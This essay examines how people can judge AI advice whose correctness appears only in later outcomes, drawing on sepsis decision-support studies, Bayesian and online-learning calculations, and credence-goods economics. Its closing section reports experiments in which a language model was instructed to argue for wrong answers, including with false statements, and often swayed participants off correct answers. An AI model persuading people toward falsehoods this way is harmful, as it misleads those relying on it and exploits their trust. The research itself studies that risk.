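# Delayed verifiability in human-AI collaboration: relying on advice that only later outcomes can test

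## Why some advice cannot be checked when it is given

Advice has delayed verifiability when people can judge it only by outcomes that appear after they have acted on it. Patients and investors have always faced this with human advisers, and they now face it with AI systems too, whose reasoning they often cannot follow. "Delayed verifiability" does not seem to be an established term. Researchers mostly write of "delayed feedback" or "delayed outcomes", as Parakh and Feigh (2026) do in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*.

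Advice on treating sepsis in intensive care is hard to check when it is given. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The doctor must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive care clinicians advice on these choices from the AI Clinician, a model that learned from the records of past patients. Every four hours, the model assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor has the highest estimated value for survival. If it recommends less fluid than the doctor had planned, nothing at the bedside settles who is right. Even the outcome may not settle it, because a patient can die after the best possible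 treatment or recover after a poor one, and will have received several more doses by then.

Sivaraman and colleagues point out that diagnosis differs from treatment. A system that looks for cancer in an X-ray can be scored against a ground truth, or correct answer, but the evidence for treatment is often thin and experts disagree. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, raises the possibility that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth at all. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) takes the more moderate view that some decisions are better than others, because clinical studies link some treatment strategies to lower mortality, but that the doctor cannot necessarily know which decisions are better when making them. The moderate view is more plausible, and the problem of verification depends on it, because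 there would be nothing to verify if no treatment were better than another.

### Advice that people can check at once

A mathematical proof is at the other extreme. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. No one could read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, ran several independent checkers and certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

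Even a very long proof can be checked because the checking is mechanical. A small piece of code, the kernel, tests each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted while the checks were running. The two communities certified both the statement and the proof.

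Code with a complete test is a humbler example. If a function accepts only a thousand possible inputs, and someone has written down the right output for each, then running it settles the matter in seconds. (Most real test suites are far from complete, and to that extent software too must wait for time to expose its faults.)

These cases differ from the sepsis case in how far the advice can be checked when it is given. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and illustrates it with a maze. If an AI draws a path from entrance to exit, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, even if finding the path took an exhaustive search. But suppose the maze has three exits and the AI is asked which is nearest. If it draws only the path to the exit it chose, the drawing shows that this exit is reachable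 but almost nothing about whether another is closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that the drawing would help someone check the answer only if it included the shortest path to each exit.

A recommendation to act is nearly always hard to check when it is given, because it compares one option with others whose outcomes the user cannot see. A player can see at once that an opening move in a long game is legal, but learns whether it was good only many moves later. The results of a career move take years to appear. Whether advice can be checked therefore depends on the specific advice, not on the adviser. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) makes a similar distinction, tying verifiability to specific advice and transparency to the system as a whole. The same model can help find a certified proof and recommend a change of job, but a proof checker can test only the proof.

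### What makes a recommendation optimal

An optimal recommendation is the option with the highest expected total result, given what was known when the adviser gave it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, supply a formal version for sequential tasks, in which each decision changes the situation in which the person makes the next. At each step *t* the person is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward *r*ₜ. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in every state. Its value over *T* steps is the expected sum of the rewards,

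J(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T],

and the optimal policy is the one that makes J as large as possible. The expectation matters, because it averages over everything that chance might do. So does the sum, because a step that pays nothing today may be worth taking for what it makes possible tomorrow.

A small example shows what follows. A user must choose between A and B, and an AI recommends B.

| Choice | Pays now | Pays later | Total |
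|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B, next step right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B, next step wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the next step turns out right. It depends partly on the user's skill and partly on facts that nobody can know in advance. The expected total of B is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*, which exceeds 7 when *p* is above 5/8. At *p* = 0.8, the expected total is 8.4, so B is the best recommendation.

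A user who follows the advice and takes B holds 0 after step one, when A would have given 4, so B looks worse. After step two the user holds 10 or 2, but never sees the 7 that A would have given, because users outside an example don't have the table. A rating given before the advice's consequences are known (a foresight rating) may therefore differ widely from one the same person gives afterwards (a hindsight rating). A user who distrusts the advice may also take B half-heartedly, ignore the plan behind it and botch the next step. That user will end with 2 and probably conclude that the advice was bad.

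Whether B was the better recommendation depends on whom the adviser had in mind, because the first move of a perfect plan can be poor advice for someone who will not carry out the rest. For someone with an even chance of getting the next step right, B is worth only 6, and A would have been the better recommendation. Bastani and colleagues allow for this by searching for the tip that most raises the expected total of a person who follows it where it applies and otherwise acts as before.

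Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to this way of framing decisions. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI which path to take. The AI correctly names the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips and suffers a head injury. They argue that it isn't obvious whether the decision was good, because the hiker's real problem included questions the AI never addressed, such as whether to wait or turn back. Expected totals make sense in "small worlds", where someone can list the options and their possible consequences. Much of life is a "large world", where nobody can make such a list and a person's goals may shift along the way.

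The objection is stronger for career advice than for a two-step game with printed payoffs. But it does not solve the user's problem. If nobody can determine, even in principle, which option had the highest expected total, later outcomes cannot settle it either, and the advice can never be verified. The definition is still a useful standard where somebody has fixed the payoffs, especially in experiments.

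### Five obstacles, of which waiting removes one

The example contains five separate obstacles to judging the advice. Only the delay itself goes away with time.

In the example, delay is the gap between the 0 at step one and the 10 or 2 at step two. A user who waits will see the later figure, but if they wait before acting, the option may expire. Indian farmers face this problem when they choose their crops around the monsoon. Researchers cited in the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* worked with about 250 villages and found that farmers would hear of the rains starting at the tip of India and then often wait to act until the rains reached them, when it can be too late to change a crop or plant more land. A user can instead watch a proxy, an early observation that stands in for the later outcome. In one of their sepsis displays,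 Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues used a patient's risk of receiving vasopressors after 12 hours as a proxy for how severe the illness would become. Proxies can mislead, as in the example, where the payoff at step one is a proxy for the total and favours the wrong option by 4 to 0.

Waiting longer does not remove the effect of luck on an outcome. At *p* = 0.8, a user who follows the right advice still ends with 2 one time in five, and that result will look the same a year later. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI gives the same forecast of repayment, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A user can average out luck only over a series of comparable decisions. The number of decisions needed can be calculated, and the calculation applies to advisers in general.

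The user also never observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had they taken the other option. A user who ends with 10 may be delighted without knowing whether A would have brought 7 or 12. More data of the same kind does not fill this gap. Hospital records, for example, show which treatments clinicians chose and what followed, but not what would have followed from the alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* treats this limitation as a crucial difficulty for systems that learn from such records. Researchers can estimate the missing results, but only by assuming that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, which is rarely true. If doctors give more of a drug to patients who look sicker in ways the records do not capture, the drug will appear harmful in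 the data. A randomised trial avoids that error, but it measures an average difference between groups and cannot show what the other treatment would have done for a particular patient.

Credit assignment, or working out which earlier decision or adviser caused a result, is difficult even when the result is known. A poor final result may reflect bad advice at the first step or a mistake at the second. Bastani and colleagues describe how experienced physicians have learned to order laboratory tests early in a patient's visit, which shortens delays. This rule is hard to discover on the job because the length of a visit also depends on the physician's many other decisions and on how crowded the hospital is. In treating sepsis, a doctor may give fluid generously now and remove it with another drug later, so the merit of the first decision depends on how well someone handles the second. With more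 than one AI adviser, people can also blame the wrong one, as Parakh and Feigh observed in a naval strategy game.

The last obstacle arises when the user rejects the advice. Someone who takes A instead of following the advice to choose B gets 7 but learns nothing about B or the adviser, whereas choosing B would have given at least one result, however noisy. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse a decision maker who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who finds out whether the machine was right only if they act. A doctor who overrules the machine's call for a biopsy never receives the tissue result that might have shown the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under some conditions the decision maker hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring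 it entirely. The decision maker can also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. So working with an AI for a long time does not guarantee an accurate opinion of it.

### What it means to rely on advice well

Reliance is acting on the AI's advice, while trust is an attitude towards the AI. A person may have one without the other. For example, a doctor with no time to think may follow a system she distrusts. Benk and Sokol note that researchers distinguish the two in principle but measure them in largely the same way, by counting how often people follow the advice.

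Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise. Over-reliance is following advice when one's own judgement was better, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that was better. Researchers use "better" in two senses. Under the common one, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded, reliance is appropriate if the AI turns out to have been right. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) express much the same idea as a rule that the person should adopt whichever answer, their own or the AI's, has the higher expected score given the information available in the case.

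The two standards can disagree when chance affects the outcome. If a user with *p* = 0.8 follows B and ends with 2, this is over-reliance when graded by outcome but the right choice when graded by strategy. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then went badly, and it is hard to say that it was. The strategy-graded standard is the right one for advice whose results come late. It also shows how easily errors go unnoticed. A user with *p* = 0.5 who follows B is over-relying, yet half the time will collect 10 and think the choice was right. A user with *p* = 0.8 who takes A is under-relying, but will get a respectable 7 and see no sign of a mistake.

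The better standard requires a basis for the expectation. One obvious source is the AI's record, which consists of outcome feedback, meaning information on how earlier decisions turned out or on whether the AI was right. The five obstacles make this feedback hard to get. Even a good record may not cover the case at hand. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, assessed an AI system's recommendations on 6,928 past patients and found that they improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases.

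Expertise can partly compensate for being unable to check advice. The same researchers gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases with one of three types of AI advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. The physicians had some independent grounds for doubting the advice, which someone in an unfamiliar field may not have.

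## Theory: how many outcomes it takes to judge an adviser

A user who cannot check advice and lacks the expertise to judge it can rely only on the adviser's record. Probability theory shows roughly how long that record must be, and how much longer it must be when outcomes are delayed or depend partly on luck. Economic models also account for the incentives of the people who sell advice, buy it or are employed to check it.

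### A good adviser and a mediocre one

Suppose an AI adviser is either good, making the right recommendation 80% of the time, or mediocre, making it 60% of the time. An ideal learner knows these two rates but not which kind of adviser this is, so it starts from even odds. Suppose also, for now, that each outcome shows clearly whether the recommendation was right.

By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by the probability of the outcome under a good adviser divided by its probability under a mediocre one. A success multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and a failure by 0.2/0.4 = 1/2, so one failure outweighs two successes.

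Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. A success adds ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 to the logarithm of the odds, and a failure subtracts ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the adviser is in fact good, the average gain per outcome is

0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.092 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. To be 95% sure, the learner needs odds of 19 to 1. Since ln 19 is about 2.94, and 2.94/0.092 is about 32, the learner needs about 32 outcomes. If the adviser is mediocre, about 28 are enough to reach 19 to 1 the other way.

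These are averages, and individual records vary a lot. If a good adviser gets 26 of its first 32 recommendations right, the odds are 28 to 1 in its favour, but with 25 right they are only 10 to 1. After exactly 32 outcomes, the odds for a good adviser have a 54% chance of being at least 19 to 1 in its favour and a 9% chance of still favouring "mediocre".

### Delay adds to the wait, but luck multiplies it

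If the learner makes one decision a day and sees each result 30 days later, the 32nd decision falls on day 32 and its result arrives on day 62. The delay adds only 30 days in total, because the learner keeps making decisions while waiting for earlier results. A learner who had to see each result before making the next decision would need about 960 days.

Luck slows learning more. Suppose that right advice leads to a good result 70% of the time and wrong advice 40%, and that the learner now sees only whether the result was good. The chance of a good result is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% with the good adviser and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 58% with the mediocre one. A good result multiplies the odds by 64/58, or about 1.10, and a bad one by 36/42, or about 0.86. The average gain falls to about 0.0075 nats per outcome, so the learner needs about 390 outcomes.

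| What the learner sees | Outcomes needed | Last result, no delay | Last result, 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice was right | 32 | day 32 | day 62 |
| Whether things turned out well | 390 | day 390 | day 420 |

Luck has shrunk the difference between the two advisers from 20 percentage points to 6. The number of outcomes needed rises roughly with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks, so a difference about a third as large takes about twelve times as long to detect. In this example, removing the luck would save nearly a year, compared with a month for removing the delay altogether.

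Even 390 outcomes are enough only because the learner knows how often right and wrong advice turn out well, which real users seldom know. If right advice turns out well 80% of the time instead of 70%, a mediocre adviser produces good results 64% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4), the same as the better adviser at 70%. A user who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell the two advisers apart, however many results they collect. They would also need some evidence of what happens when people take the other option.

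Someone who makes a decision only once learns little about the adviser from the result. A single good result raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to 52%, and a single bad one lowers it to 46%. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a career or a cancer treatment can therefore learn about the adviser mainly from other people's results. For a cancer treatment, a hospital might collect 390 comparable results in a few months.

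The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent and that the adviser's accuracy stays fixed. If the developer replaces the underlying model before day 420, the second assumption fails and the learner must partly start again. The figures describe an ideal learner, and only experiments can show how people actually update their opinions.

### What delay costs someone who must keep choosing

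Most users have to act every day while they are still judging an adviser, and they lose something through their mistakes in the meantime. Online learning theory studies a learner who makes a series of choices and improves as results come in. It measures the learner's loss as *regret*, which is the total reward of the best fixed strategy, picked with hindsight, minus the learner's own total. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much regret delay can add.

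The answer depends on what the learner may assume about the world. In a *stochastic* problem, outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For this case Joulani and colleagues prove that

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ*G*ᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is how far option *i* falls short of the best option on average, and *G*ᵢ is the expected maximum number of that option's results outstanding at any one time. Suppose a learner must choose each day between the two advisers above, whose advice turns out well 64% and 58% of the time. With a 30-day delay, at most 30 results are outstanding, so the delay adds at most 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 good results to the learner's losses, however many years the learner continues.

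In the proof, the learner runs an algorithm designed for immediate feedback and keeps a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm picks an option, the learner gives the algorithm the next result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result arrives. This works because each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't matter which decision produced a given result.

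In an *adversarial* problem, the learner assumes nothing about how outcomes arise. There need not be a hostile opponent, because the world may keep changing on its own, as markets do. Old results are then no substitute for new ones. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of the algorithm, each of which waits for its own last result before choosing again. With a fixed delay of 30 rounds, there are 31 copies, and each learns from only one round in 31. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it typically does, the delay multiplies the regret bound by √31, or about 5.6.

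These upper bounds limit the harm that delay must do, but they do not prove that it does that much. Matching lower bounds existed only for the case where the learner also sees how the other options would have turned out. Joulani and colleagues believed that the contrast between delay adding to the harm and multiplying it was right in general, but said they could not prove it.

The assumptions also remove several obstacles that real users face. Every result is assumed to arrive eventually, labelled with the decision it belongs to, so credit assignment is trivial. In the stochastic case, today's choice does not change tomorrow's situation, which excludes sequential tasks such as treating sepsis. The length of the delay must also be unrelated to the result. Lending violates this condition because a borrower may default within months but takes years to finish repaying, so the early results of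 a sound loan book look worse than the final ones.

### Rejected advice leaves no evidence

So far the learner has received a result for every recommendation, but a user who rejects advice usually receives none.

An extension of the first example, with clear outcomes and no luck, shows the effect. Suppose the user's own judgement is right 70% of the time, which is better than the mediocre adviser and worse than the good one. Following the AI then makes sense as long as the odds on "good" are at least even. Suppose also that the user starts out mildly optimistic, at 3 to 2, and the adviser really is good. The first recommendation has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, the odds drop to 3 to 4 and the user stops following the advice. The user then gets no further results, so the odds never recover. Other users see a few successes first and give up later. Across all the sequences of results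 that a good adviser can produce, nearly half of such users abandon it permanently.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. A user who follows a mediocre adviser keeps receiving results, and enough of them are failures to push the odds below even sooner or later. Under-reliance can therefore sustain itself in a way that over-reliance, in this simple setting, cannot. (In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, errors can last in both directions.)

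Users could escape by occasionally following the AI just to learn more. A forward-looking learner would do some of this, and the algorithms that Joulani and colleagues study do it by design. But a doctor who follows advice she believes is inferior in order to test it is experimenting on a patient.

Researchers call data of this kind selectively labelled, because outcomes exist only for the cases that someone chose. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The same is true of admissions. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* describes how a new law in 1979 made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely on impressions from interviews. Without the law, the school could have observed only the students its interviewers liked. If most of those students did well, the interviewers would have felt vindicated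 whether or not the interviews had any value. The paper's experiments showed that such impressions can inspire confidence even when the interviews are useless.

Selection of this kind also affects the successes. A manager who hires the candidate an AI recommends may give that person better training and more interesting projects. The hire then does well partly because of the recommendation, and the AI's record improves.

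Some advice avoids the problem because users see the outcome whether or not they follow it. A person who ignores a forecast of rain and leaves the umbrella at home still finds out whether it rained. Users can therefore judge a forecaster they do not trust by recording how often it is right, without acting on its forecasts, but they can seldom judge recommendations to act this way.

### When the adviser has something to sell

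The learner in these calculations doubts the adviser's ability but not its honesty. Economists have mostly studied the reverse case, in which an expert knows what the customer needs but may lie about it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence goods* for what such experts sell. Buyers can judge some goods by inspecting them and others by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* defines credence goods as those whose buyers can see how much they benefited but still cannot judge whether they received what they needed.

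*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives examples of how outcomes can make bad advice look good and good advice look bad. Brakes work after a mechanic replaces the shoes too early, and a patient recovers after the needless removal of an appendix. But a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Working brakes are as likely after an unnecessary repair as after a necessary one, so the ratio of the two probabilities in the earlier arithmetic is 1, and the odds that the mechanic is honest stay the same however many repaired brakes work.

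The kind of fraud that remains possible depends on what the customer can check. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a garage as an example. If customers pay only when the car runs again, but cannot see what the mechanic did, the mechanic's best fraud is to do a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one. If customers can see which parts were replaced, this fraud no longer works, and the mechanic is tempted instead to do an expensive repair that the car did not need. The paper also cites some evidence that customers' knowledge matters. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

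Their main result is that a market can keep experts honest without customers ever learning to judge the advice. This happens under three conditions:

- The experts' customers are alike.
- Diagnosis and treatment go together so closely that a customer who has had the diagnosis stays for the treatment.
- Either the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or the law makes the expert liable for a treatment that was too little.

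Experts then do best by posting prices that remove their own reason to cheat.

AI advice does not always meet these conditions. A person can take a chatbot's diagnosis to any doctor, so diagnosis and treatment can come from different sources. That weakens the second condition, but it also means the adviser may have nothing to gain from an expensive treatment. An AI that recommends its owner's products is more like the mechanic. Liability is hard to enforce when results come late and depend on luck, because a user whose investment fails cannot easily show that the advice was inappropriate. Several of the models that Dulleck and Kerschbamer survey avoid this difficulty by assuming that the right treatment always solves the problem.

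With an AI, the adviser's goal can also be disclosed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the credence-goods model to experts that are language models. If consumers can see that a model's objective is to maximise the combined payoff of expert and consumer, they should expect no undertreatment, because undertreatment always lowers that payoff. Disclosing the objective then serves the same purpose as a liability rule. This argument assumes that the objective governs what the model recommends, which users would find as hard to verify as the advice itself.

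Buyers need a good product as well as an honest seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave aside differences in ability between experts, but these are central to the "market for lemons", an economic theory that began with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only what an average product is worth. Sellers of good products then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and, with it, the price.

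*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) adapts this theory to the choice of an AI system. In its model, a good system is right 90% of the time, a "lemon" 15%, and users on their own 55%. A right answer earns 30 coins, so users earn an average of 27 coins per decision with a good system, 4.5 with a lemon and 16.5 alone. Delegating to a randomly chosen system therefore earns more than deciding alone only if fewer than about 47% of systems are lemons. If 60% are lemons, delegating earns an average of 3 coins less per decision.

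A partial label can reverse this. Suppose every good system carries a badge for high accuracy, and so do a third of the lemons, because they do well on benchmarks but not in practice. Among the systems with a badge, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, are good. A user who chooses one of them gains 3 coins on average instead of losing 3, without having judged any recommendations.

The model assumes, but cannot show, that users know how common lemons are and how much to trust the badge, and that they care only about average earnings. When Erlei and colleagues ran the market with real participants, one group could identify the good systems with certainty. In theory, anyone in that group who was less than 90% accurate should have delegated every decision, but the group delegated 58% of its decisions. Participants learned the result immediately after each decision, so delay cannot explain the gap.

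### Who checks the work, and what checking costs

In organisations, the person who relies on an AI is often not the one who bears most of the loss when it fails. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend on checking its output. If the worker delegates, the chance of success is

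*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ × *p*_w,

where *p*ₐ and *p*_w are the success rates of the AI and the worker, and φ is the chance that the worker's checking catches an error. The second term covers the cases in which the AI is wrong, the worker notices, and the worker then does the task correctly.

Their main numerical example shows how the worker's and employer's interests diverge. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 2 units. A worker who delegates without checking loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units from the lower success rate but saves 2 units of effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 and saves 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, for a net loss of 2. This loss doesn't come from misjudging the AI, since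 the worker delegates knowing that it is less accurate.

A worker who doesn't check the AI's work does better to delegate if doing the task by hand costs more than 1.4 units, and to do it by hand if it costs less. The worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing, and two nearly identical workers can behave in opposite ways. Workers who are good at spotting errors do better to delegate and check, which can leave the employer better off than before the AI was available.

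With the same figures, a better AI can leave the employer worse off. If its success rate rises to 70%, the cutoff falls from 1.4 units to 0.7, so a worker whose effort costs 1 unit now delegates without checking. The employer loses 1.3 units and saves 0.3.

Huang and colleagues also consider a worker who mistakenly believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is 65%. That worker switches at the same point, and the employer's loss grows to 2.3 units. By the method used for the two advisers above, an ideal learner would need about 510 clear outcomes to establish that the rate is 65% and not 70%. When outcomes are slow and scarce, a five-point error can therefore last for years, even though it is large enough to change what people do.

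However, the model describes one worker and one task, with no memory, so it leaves out the learning that would correct such a belief. It also assumes that effort can reveal errors before the outcome is known. When only later events can show how good a recommendation was, φ stays close to zero however hard the worker checks. Careful delegation is then no longer an option, and the worker must either do the task alone or rely on the AI unchecked. Huang and colleagues fit the model to one radiologist's readings of 38 chest X-rays and infer that checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but they present this as an illustration, not a test.

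Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put delay at the centre of their account of what checking costs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In their model the cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback latency ÷ experience.

Feedback latency is the time until the true result is known, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a new company. A longer wait raises the cost of verification even if the checker does little in the meantime, because someone remains accountable for the decision until then. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive.

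An organisation will verify a task only if doing so costs less than it is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Advice with long-delayed results falls there almost by definition. They argue that the zone will grow because computing power becomes cheaper, while people gain experience only through practice. If AI takes over the routine work that juniors used to learn from, fewer people will later be able to judge its advice. This is plausible, but the loss of practice is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

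The formula also leaves out luck, which added the most time in the worked example. Under the formula, a share tip that pays off or fails tomorrow is easy to verify, because the true result is known once the latency has passed. Tomorrow's price will show whether the tip made money, but an investor might need hundreds of such results to judge the tipster. Better monitoring or an early proxy can shorten the latency but doesn't remove the luck from the results.

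## Experiments that give or withhold feedback on single judgements

An ideal learner needs dozens of clear outcomes to judge an adviser, and hundreds if luck affects the outcomes. Researchers have mostly studied real people by giving them a series of separate questions with known answers, along with advice from an AI. Some participants see the right answer straight away and others never see it. Those who never see it are in much the same position as someone whose results are still months away, while those who do show how someone might use results once they arrive.

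### Five conversations with an AI assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with the same basic design. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

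The adviser was a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last). The researchers told it which answer to argue for on each question and allowed it to make false statements. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, which was the test, the adviser argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but not that it had been told what to argue.

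In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates saw the right answer after each conversation. The unhelpful assistant gave four wrong answers in a row before the fifth question, which was one the students had been unsure about. On that question, 95% switched to the helpful assistant's answer, 80% to the mixed assistant's and 61% to the unhelpful assistant's. In the second experiment, 128 undergraduates went through the same steps but never saw the right answers. The figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so without feedback the unhelpful assistant's earlier errors did little to reduce switching.

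These two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. For the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many people abandoned their correct answer.

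| | Helpful so far | Unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the assistant with the better record far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful assistant slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but that gap could easily be chance, since the two groups had only 97 people in total.

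Everyone who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question made a mistake, because that answer was always wrong. The people who had learned from feedback that their assistant was helpful had the worst results, but deferring to it was reasonable. Feedback had shown them that the assistant was right on all four earlier questions, while their own confident answers were right on only two. The percentages therefore measure whether people respond to an adviser's record, and a high percentage is not in itself a sign of poor judgement.

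Conversations were much more persuasive than hints (42% against 17% overall). A good record helped both about equally on the main measure, though it helped conversations somewhat more on a secondary measure, the change in confidence. The simplest explanation is that people learn how reliable the assistant's answers are, and that fluent argument has a separate persuasive effect. Four short conversations did not seem to build any special rapport.

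In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants. Of the adults recruited online, 263 received advice, always with feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. On the last question, having a perfect record instead of a mixed one raised GPT-5's success from 55% to 90%. For human advisers, it rose from 45% to 51%, which could be chance.

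These human advisers were laypeople who argued for assigned answers, often against their own view, on questions they had found hard themselves. Even when the assigned answer was true, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Someone who heard a bad argument for a right answer had some reason not to give the adviser much credit. So the experiment compares an AI with another layperson, and people might respond quite differently to the record of a doctor or a financial planner.

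When the AI disagreed with people on the first question, before it had any track record, 83% switched to its answer, compared with 50% when the adviser was human. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting AI advisers and lose that trust if feedback shows errors. If so, a long wait for results is more dangerous with a bad assistant than with a good one, because people go on trusting the bad one until they see its errors.

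### Doubting the argument but not the adviser

People without feedback still had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had just resisted several false arguments were no more sceptical of the same assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

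This matters for advice with delayed results because noticing individual errors is one of the few ways to judge an adviser before the results arrive. But it works only for people who already know something, and people usually ask for advice when they are unsure. Across the four experiments, the AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points if the participant was 90% confident at the start, and about one point if they were 50% confident.

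Even people who formed a low opinion of the assistant often followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% adopted its last answer. Because trust and reliance can differ in this way, questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour.

Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for being right, so they may not have tried very hard. All five conversations took place in one session, and the participants who got no feedback were all undergraduates. The assistant was also following instructions to mislead people. A model that is wrong without such instructions may argue less skilfully for its answer or express more doubt, which might make the error easier to spot.

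### When people can judge an adviser without feedback

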